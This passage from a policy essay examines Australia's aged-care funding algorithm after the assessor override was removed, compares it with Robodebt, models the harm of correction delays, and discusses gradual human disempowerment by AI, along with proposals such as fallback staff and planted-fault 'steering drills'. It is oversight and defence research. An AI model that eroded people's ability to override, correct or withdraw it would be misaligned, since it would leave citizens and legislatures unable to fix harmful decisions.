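According to The Medical Republic, assessors could override the aged-care algorithm in the trials, but in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget the government decided to remove that power. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance had promised an override.

- **1 November 2025.** The new Aged Care Act took effect, and assessors could no longer change a funding level or a priority category.
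- **February 2026.** National media reported assessments that critics called "cruel" and "inhumane", after months of complaints. The department attributed wrong results to human assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.
- **Mid-April.** The Ombudsman announced an investigation. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that it would cover complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself.
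- **Early June.** The government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were. It also began a three-month review, which left out human oversight, as Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported. Delegates gained the power to send an assessment back once if they found errors in it.
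- **2 July.** The Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against. That morning the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised a narrower change of his own (Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).
- **18 August.** The Senate called on the government to abolish the tool, a day after a television investigation by *Four Corners*. The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) prints the motion, which did not bind the government.
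- **6 October.** The department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels.
- **26 October.** The Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

The bill would have let assessors depart from the algorithm's result when their professional judgement differed, let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment, and required decision notices to explain how the tool was used. The clause on notices would help most if each notice gave the assessor's judgement next to the algorithm's result. An older person who learned that the assessor had favoured a higher level would have a strong reason to appeal, and the department could count how often this happened.

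The bill does not appear to have become law. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee was still calling for legislation to allow an override. The House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, would also have to pass the bill, so one chamber can again block a change that the other wants. Under Rae's alternative, a delegate could refer a case to the head of the department, who could use discretion. Rae expects this to help only a "small number" of people. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

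The tool's rules are fixed, but the Ombudsman called it a "technological black box" because public information did not adequately explain how answers on the form led to a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission, one of which called for plain-language explanations and public access to the rules behind automated decisions. The Ombudsman welcomed the October release but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result, which is a good test of any such disclosure.

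### Who noticed, and from what

Complaints about the tool started with people who had their own view of the right answer. An assessor had just spent up to three hours with the person being assessed, and relatives knew how much help that person needed. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr told the Senate about someone with motor neurone disease who had sought more support, a case in which a lay listener could see the problem. People could compare these judgements with the algorithm's result, as they could with teachers' grades in the A-level dispute.

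Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the popular comparison with Robodebt is inexact, because Robodebt sent notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an assessor still interviews each older person. That difference probably helped, because assessors who had lost the power to correct a result could still recognise a bad one and complain about it.

Liao counts 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June, about ten times the monthly rate of the previous financial year, which had 170 in total. Officials had finalised 606 of them. They confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of the two groups combined. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

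This 59 per cent is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result. Some changes may also have corrected an assessor's entry rather than a fault in the algorithm. Ageing Australia, an association of care providers, gave the government a list of more than 150 incorrect outcomes (Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*), but the list does not show how common such outcomes are. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

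The department's explanations contributed little to the Senate's vote for an override, which came three months before the department published its account of the algorithm. When assessors could still change a result, each change left a record that they had disagreed with the algorithm. Removing the override ended those records. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the outcome. An agency that wants to keep an algorithm's result final can still let assessors record what they would have decided.

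The government's defence of the tool is stronger than its defence of Robodebt. Funding is limited, and officials told senators that under the old system some regions approved up to 60 per cent of packages at the highest level, compared with 20 to 25 per cent nationally. Some people received more than they needed, which contributed to $4 billion in unspent funds. An unrestricted override could bring back those regional differences. The department also cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman found that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

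The tool may not have drifted from its mandate either, because the Act itself forbids the override. Much of the dispute is about whether Parliament should have forbidden it.

| | Robodebt | Aged-care tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Recipients, then tribunal members and lawyers | Assessors, families and care providers |
| What they compared | The debt and their own payslips | The funding level and the person's visible needs |
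| From launch to national attention | About 4 months from automation in September 2016 | About 3 months |
| From national attention to the first adverse official finding | About 2 months, in an unpublished tribunal decision | About 8 months, in the Ombudsman's report |
| From that finding to a change | 32 months | Limited review route due after 2 to 3 months |

### What each month of delay costs

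Suppose a faulty rule leads an agency to award too little home support to 500 people a month. It takes two months for anyone to notice, six more to diagnose the fault and another six to change the rule. By then the agency has made 7,000 wrong decisions, 500 in each of the 14 months.

The harm grows faster than that count, because each person goes without proper support until somebody corrects the decision. If the agency corrects everyone's level on the day it changes the rule, the first people affected have waited 14 months and the last almost no time. The average is seven months, which makes 49,000 months of inadequate support. With r wrong decisions a month and a total delay of T months, the sum is

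r × T² / 2,

so doubling the delay quadruples the harm.

| What the agency does | People affected | Months of inadequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the rule and corrects everyone after 14 months | 7,000 | 49,000 |
| Does the same after 11 months | 5,500 | 30,250 |
| Changes the rule after 14 months, then corrects 1,000 people a month | 7,000 | 73,500 |
| Suspends the rule after 3 months and corrects everyone after 14 | 1,500 | 18,750 |

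Shortening the delay by three months cuts it by about a fifth but reduces the harm by almost two-fifths. Changing the rule only for new applicants would leave 7,000 people with too little support, so the Senate bill's right to reassessment could matter as much as the override.

The last row assumes that the rule's replacement makes no mistakes. If assessors working without the algorithm would underfund 200 people a month, 11 months of suspension would add 12,100 months of inadequate support, bringing the total to 30,850. If they would underfund 500 a month, the total would be 49,000 again, and suspension would have gained nothing. Someone deciding whether to suspend a system therefore needs an estimate of how well the alternative works, as well as evidence that the system is faulty.

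Automation makes delay more harmful because it raises r. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week, so its total for one month exceeded the number of mismatches staff had handled in four years under the old process, although not every letter led to a false debt. A learning model would probably also take longer to diagnose than a rule that divides a year's income by 26.

### What a forum needs besides reasons

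After an institution gives its reasons, the forum will usually want to know something those reasons left out. When senators questioned officials about the aged-care tool, they asked when the government was first briefed on using an algorithm, and the official could only promise to answer later. Ministers refused to give a Senate committee the legal advice on Robodebt. The Royal Commission could compel documents and testimony, and in under a year it established much of what the Senate had been unable to find out. A right to ask further questions has to include a right to documents, data and a working copy of the system, because otherwise the institution can delay diagnosis for as long as it likes.

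The institution should also have to answer by a fixed date. Suppose the law had required the department, within 28 days of losing a case on a point that affected many other people, to appeal, change its method or publish its reasons for continuing. It would have had to choose by 5 April 2017. An appeal might have shown that Carney was wrong, but the public would still have learned of the dispute more than two years earlier. Missing the deadline should automatically trigger a consequence, such as a halt to collecting similar debts, because a legislature that has to vote on each penalty may deadlock. In the aged-care case, the department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation for an override law.

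Neither the Ombudsman nor the Senate acting alone could suspend or amend either system. The Federal Court could declare a debt unlawful, but only after someone had sued and continued the case. A legislature could give a tribunal or an independent officer the power to suspend an automated rule for, say, 60 days. The suspension would then lapse unless a court extended it.

The main objection is that an unelected official could then interrupt a policy that voters had chosen, possibly at great expense. Rae claimed that the Senate's override bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan describes those figures as unsubstantiated, but the concern about longer waits is reasonable. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to ANAO. An agency should therefore prepare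 a fallback in advance, so that during a suspension assessments can continue with decisions made by assessors or under an earlier version of the rule. A minister who says the fallback would cost billions should have to show the calculation.

Changing a law may not change the software that applies it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system, can stop job seekers' benefits if they miss required activities. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the system to match, and it kept stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years. The departments responsible accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including to set up ways to correct automation errors quickly (Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers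 adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025)).

The law forbids assessors to override the funding level that the aged-care tool's algorithm sets, so changing the software would not be enough. To change course, an institution needs both the legal authority and a named person who can alter the running system. If a supplier holds the code, the contract should require the supplier to make a lawful change by a set date and at a price agreed beforehand. Otherwise the agency may have to negotiate while the system keeps applying the faulty rule.

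Finally, someone has to check later whether decisions have changed. *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022) reviewed how agencies had implemented the Ombudsman's recommendations over the two years to June 2021. Such a review is useful, but an agency can implement a recommendation without changing many outcomes. For example, the aged-care department could open its review route in January 2027, as promised, and then turn down almost everyone who applies.

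A better check would be to have assessors record the funding level they think is appropriate before they see the algorithm's, and to compare both with the level each person finally receives. If the final level was at least two steps below the assessor's in 8 per cent of cases before January and in 7 per cent afterwards, the route would have made little difference, however many escalated cases the department reported. The assessors may be too generous, so independent clinicians should reassess a random sample of the remaining 7 per cent before anyone concludes that those cases are mistakes.

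## Testing whether people can still steer

A government could give full and faithful reasons for every decision and still ignore everyone who objected. Reasons give citizens information, which helps them only if the government has some incentive to care how they respond. Much of citizens' bargaining power comes from the state's need for their work, taxes and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need.

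Welfare payments could replace lost wages, but they would not restore citizens' bargaining power, because the state would no longer need taxes from the people it supports. Protest may also weaken if security services use AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Someone whose claim is refused might then receive an honest letter, see from it what the agency did wrong, and still have no way to make anyone fix it.

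Even a government that wanted to change course might be unable to. The agency may no longer employ anyone who can run the service without the system. It may also depend on its supplier, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that ending an AI agent's work can be costly or impractical. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that hand over more control. They add that people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so there can be fewer people able to replace the system even before an agency automates anything.

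Evidence on lost skills is mixed, and much of it comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In procedures done without the software, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised and covered only the three months before and after the introduction, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such software, and found no significant loss of skill after it was removed.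 In both countries the doctors kept performing the procedure themselves, whereas an agency that dismisses its caseworkers loses both the staff and their regular practice.

### Delegation that people can take back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A legislature can therefore protect people's ability to regain influence even as it delegates more to AI.

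An agency can delegate in stages, letting the system decide a tenth of claims, chosen at random, then a third, then two-thirds. It might pause at each stage until independent reviewers have compared the system's decisions with those of staff. Staff would stay practised at deciding claims, and the legislature could still compare the system with people, which it can't do once the system decides everything. But each stage can look reasonable while the stages together remove the people who could object, so the legislature also has to decide in advance where to stop. Caputo suggests marking some areas as non-delegable. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) would include decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power or have irreversible consequences, which would leave much of child protection with people.

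An agency can prepare for the loss of staff by keeping a working fallback, a small team that still decides cases without the AI system. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a month, a caseworker can decide 50, and it keeps 10 caseworkers who decide 500 claims without the system. They couldn't take over immediately, because the full load needs 200 people. But if each caseworker could train four recruits every three months, and the recruits could then train others, the agency would have 50 caseworkers after three months and 250 after six. If it had kept only two, it would need nine months. The fallback costs money every month and seems to produce nothing, so competitive pressure and tight budgets will keep putting it at risk.

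When a system's authority expires unless renewed, those who want to keep its policy have to win a vote. In the earlier example of a deadlocked legislature, the Senate could block the House's attempt to return policy from 60 to 50. If the system's authority expired after three years and policy then returned to 50, the Senate would need the House's consent to keep 60. The House could demand a new justification and refuse to renew without a good one. But if the lapse stopped benefit payments altogether instead of returning policy to 50, the House would probably renew almost anything. Renewal can also become a formality, especially once AI drafts the justification and summarises it for the members who vote.

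Exit terms in contracts reduce dependence on a supplier. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that people who let software act in their online accounts should be able to end its authority without losing the account, and that ending it should cancel active credentials and stop pending actions. An agency likewise needs to be able to drop a supplier without interrupting the service. The contract could require the supplier to hand over the claim records and every model version that has decided claims, and to keep the system running for a fixed handover period. It should also cover any AI agents to which the supplier's agent has passed work. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a design in which revoking one agent's credentials automatically revokes those of every agent below it. None of this helps much if there is no other supplier, or if all the suppliers build on the same underlying model.

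These arrangements make a change of course feasible for a government that wants one or still obeys its legislature. The objection is right that they don't restore citizens' bargaining power, and a state that no longer needed its people could repeal the expiry date and close the fallback. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that legislators should tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Expiry dates and fallbacks should be enacted early for the same reason.

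### Measures of human influence

A legislature would want to know how much influence people still have before it is too late to act. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures:

- **The economy.** They would track the share of national income that goes to workers (about 60 per cent in the United States for over a century), a separate share for AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
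- **Culture.** They would compare how much widely consumed content people and AI create, and record how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are.
- **Politics.** They would follow the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

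Most of these figures measure how much AI does, not whether people can change what it does. A legislature might have firm control over a fully automated tax office and little over a ministry staffed by human clerks. The last political measure comes closest to what a legislature needs, but Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how to calculate it. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where any tipping points lie.

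Public trust would be a poor substitute for such a measure. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people may trust an AI system most where they can check it least. A system that optimises a stated goal looks more objective than an official using personal judgement, and in a very complex field nobody can show otherwise. Sahoo also warns that a complaints procedure can make an institution look accountable, and so encourage further delegation, even if AI reviews the complaints and almost none succeed. Both arguments are plausible, but Sahoo doesn't test them.

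The paper mainly claims that governments gradually lose the ability to contest AI decisions because they neglect slow, invisible problems in favour of visible crises. In its model, an institution that delegates everything loses 8 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, or 17 per cent if staff never use that capacity. After ten years, it would have 43 per cent of its original capacity with regular practice (0.92¹⁰) and 16 per cent without it (0.83¹⁰). Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, and ordinary safeguards such as complaints registers only delay it.

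That conclusion follows partly from the way Sahoo set up the model. The main equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. The timing also depends heavily on the assumed rates, and ranges from 8 to 50 years. The historical check is weak too, because it treats $150 billion of prevention spending in 2007 as about 86 per cent of US federal spending, when total federal spending was well over $2 trillion.

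Sahoo's proposed warning signs are more useful. They include a growing gap between the speed of AI recommendations and the speed of human decisions, shorter careers among experts in preventive work, and fewer challenges to what AI recommends. Fewer challenges, though, may mean either that people are satisfied or that they have stopped checking. Someone could test this by planting an error and seeing whether anyone objects.

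### Whether people would resist anyway

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would become disempowered without much resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. People form views about what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters campaigned for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier groups did. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the mere expectation of an AI breakthrough disrupts society enough to redirect AI's development.

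This is a good reason to doubt that any loss of influence would be smooth or worldwide, and it partly answers the objection about bargaining power, since people may defend their leverage before they lose it. But it barely weakens the case for testing. Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen whoever was in charge. People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices until authority has gone. A failed test would give people something specific to organise around while they could still respond through ordinary politics.

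His critique does affect who should take the test. Officials working on their own may miss problems that an angry public would point out, as relatives did with Australia's aged-care tool. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) likewise argues that people stay in charge of what they delegate only if some of them can interpret the systems, those affected can challenge them, and institutions can revise them. Claimants' advisers and journalists should therefore take the test, as well as auditors and committee staff.

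### A steering drill

One way to test whether people can still steer an institution is to give them a known problem to correct. An independent tester, perhaps the national audit office, copies an agency's system and plants a change that departs from the mandate. The copy decides old claims, so nobody loses a benefit. Teams of overseers receive only the reasons and records that the law entitles them to, and try to find the problem and correct it. The tester, who knows what the unaltered system would have decided, measures:

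- the share of teams that notice something is wrong;
- the share that name the cause;
- the time until someone gives an effective order;
- how far decisions return to those of the unaltered system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts flagging a case or escalating a decision as an intervention. The drill needs a stricter standard, since Australian senators flagged the aged-care tool's faults for months. An order should count as effective only once somebody has changed the copy of the system and its decisions have changed too. The order should go through the agency's real lawyers, managers and supplier at their usual pace.

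To find out whether reasons make a difference, the tester also needs a control group that sees outcomes but no reasons. Suppose the unaltered system refuses 4,000 of 10,000 claims in a month, and monthly refusals normally range from 3,850 to 4,150. The tester alters a copy of the system so that it rejects photographed documents. The copy refuses 4,300 claims, and refusals for a missing document rise from 400 to 700. The tester randomly picks 20 of 40 teams to see both reasons and outcomes, while the other 20 see only which claims the system paid or refused. Every team also reviews an unaltered copy, without knowing which copy is which. These invented results show what the tester might find.

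| | Reasons and outcomes | Outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that raised an alarm about the altered copy | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Teams that raised an alarm about the unaltered copy | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Teams that named the cause | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Teams with an effective order within 30 days | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Days until half the teams had an effective order | 19 | Not reached |
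| Average share of decisions restored | 44 per cent | 3 per cent |

The false alarms matter because a team that always raised an alarm would catch every planted change. Reasons increased the share of teams that noticed the change by 35 percentage points, but with only 20 teams in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 63 points. A drill of this size can therefore show that reasons help, but not precisely how much.

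The tester calculates the share of decisions restored by running the same claims again after the order:

1 − (decisions that still differ from the unaltered system's) / 300.

A team that gives no effective order scores zero, and one that makes things worse scores below zero. Suppose a team in the control group sees that refusals have risen to 4,300 and has the agency lower its evidence threshold until they return to 4,000. Only 60 of the 300 extra payments go to people whose photographed documents the copy had rejected. The other 240 go to people whom the unaltered system would have refused, while 240 people are still waiting for money they should have received. Wrong decisions have risen from 300 to 480, so the team scores −60 per cent. It noticed the problem but made things worse because it didn't know the cause.

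The table also helps show whether teams lacked information or power. Twelve teams named the cause and 11 obtained an effective order, so the agency would gain most from helping more teams find the cause. If 12 had named it but only one had obtained an effective order, better reasons would have achieved little, and the agency would have needed clearer authority, better technical access or a different contract.

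The tester should vary the planted changes. If the copy refused more rural claimants without changing its stated grounds, teams given its reasons might do no better than the control group. The legislature would then know to require figures by area. Some rounds should forbid AI assistance. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that human institutions must have the power to override an AI system, and that using this power must not require abilities they lack. If teams succeed only when another AI system explains the records to them, the legislature depends on that system too.

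A drill can test only part of the objection about lost bargaining power. A minister gives up nothing by changing a copy of a service, so a government that intended to ignore its citizens could still do well in the drill. Switching the real service to its fallback for a day would be a harder test, because it would cost money and inconvenience people. The legislature would learn something useful if a government refused to do even that.

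### Planted errors and emergency exercises

Parts of this drill already exist elsewhere. The US Transportation Security Administration regularly tries to get guns and simulated bombs past its own airport screeners, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a related test, fictional weapons appear on X-ray images of real bags, according to a GAO description quoted by HSToday.

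Finding a weakness this way has not reliably led anyone to fix it. The full report behind that testimony, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities for correction since 2015 and the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months to assign an office to start work. A steering drill would miss this kind of failure if it stopped once a team noticed the problem.

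The airport tests also show why the tester should know the cause in advance. Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) reported that inspectors did not record equipment failures, partly because a missed item could have several causes. If testers plant one change at a time in a drill, they can judge whether a team has correctly identified it.

The federal health-insurance marketplace is a closer parallel to a benefits agency. GAO submits fictitious applicants to it, and the marketplace approved subsidised cover for all four submitted in October 2024. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that 18 of 20 other fictitious applicants had cover as of September 2025. GAO cautions that so few cases can't show how common fraud is. But it got similar results from 2014 to 2016, so the marketplace evidently hasn't fixed the weakness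 despite repeated findings.

People who check plausible documents for errors may miss most of them. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found about three or fewer. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment of this kind in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none. Compared with these findings, the invented result of 16 out of 20 teams is optimistic, although a team that can count reasons across 10,000 claims has an advantage over one person reading one paper.

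Emergency exercises come closer to testing a whole response, since participants must make decisions and coordinate with other organisations. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* that such exercises have helped organisations find gaps in their plans, but few studies examine whether they improve performance in real emergencies. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, 10 evaluated a single exercise, and only six reported enough detail to meet more than half of the quality criteria. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. Planting known faults would at least let testers see which of them participants missed.

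Health agencies don't always hold these exercises either. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (October 2026) cites an assessment that found regular exercises in about half of the first 15 European countries examined. A legislature that wants steering drills should therefore set dates for them in law and give the tester a separate budget.

The steering drill is still a proposal, and no trials support it. The airport, insurance and journal tests measure whether people or systems catch a planted fault, and emergency exercises rehearse a response. None of them tests whether required reasons help overseers return an AI-run institution to its mandate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so that research doesn't fill the gap.

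A first trial could use one agency's old claims, plant a few changes, and randomly assign teams to see the reasons or not. Researchers would then have to repeat the trial at several agencies and follow them for some years to see whether those with better scores also correct real faults sooner. Until that is done, a high score could mean only that the overseers have had practice at drills.
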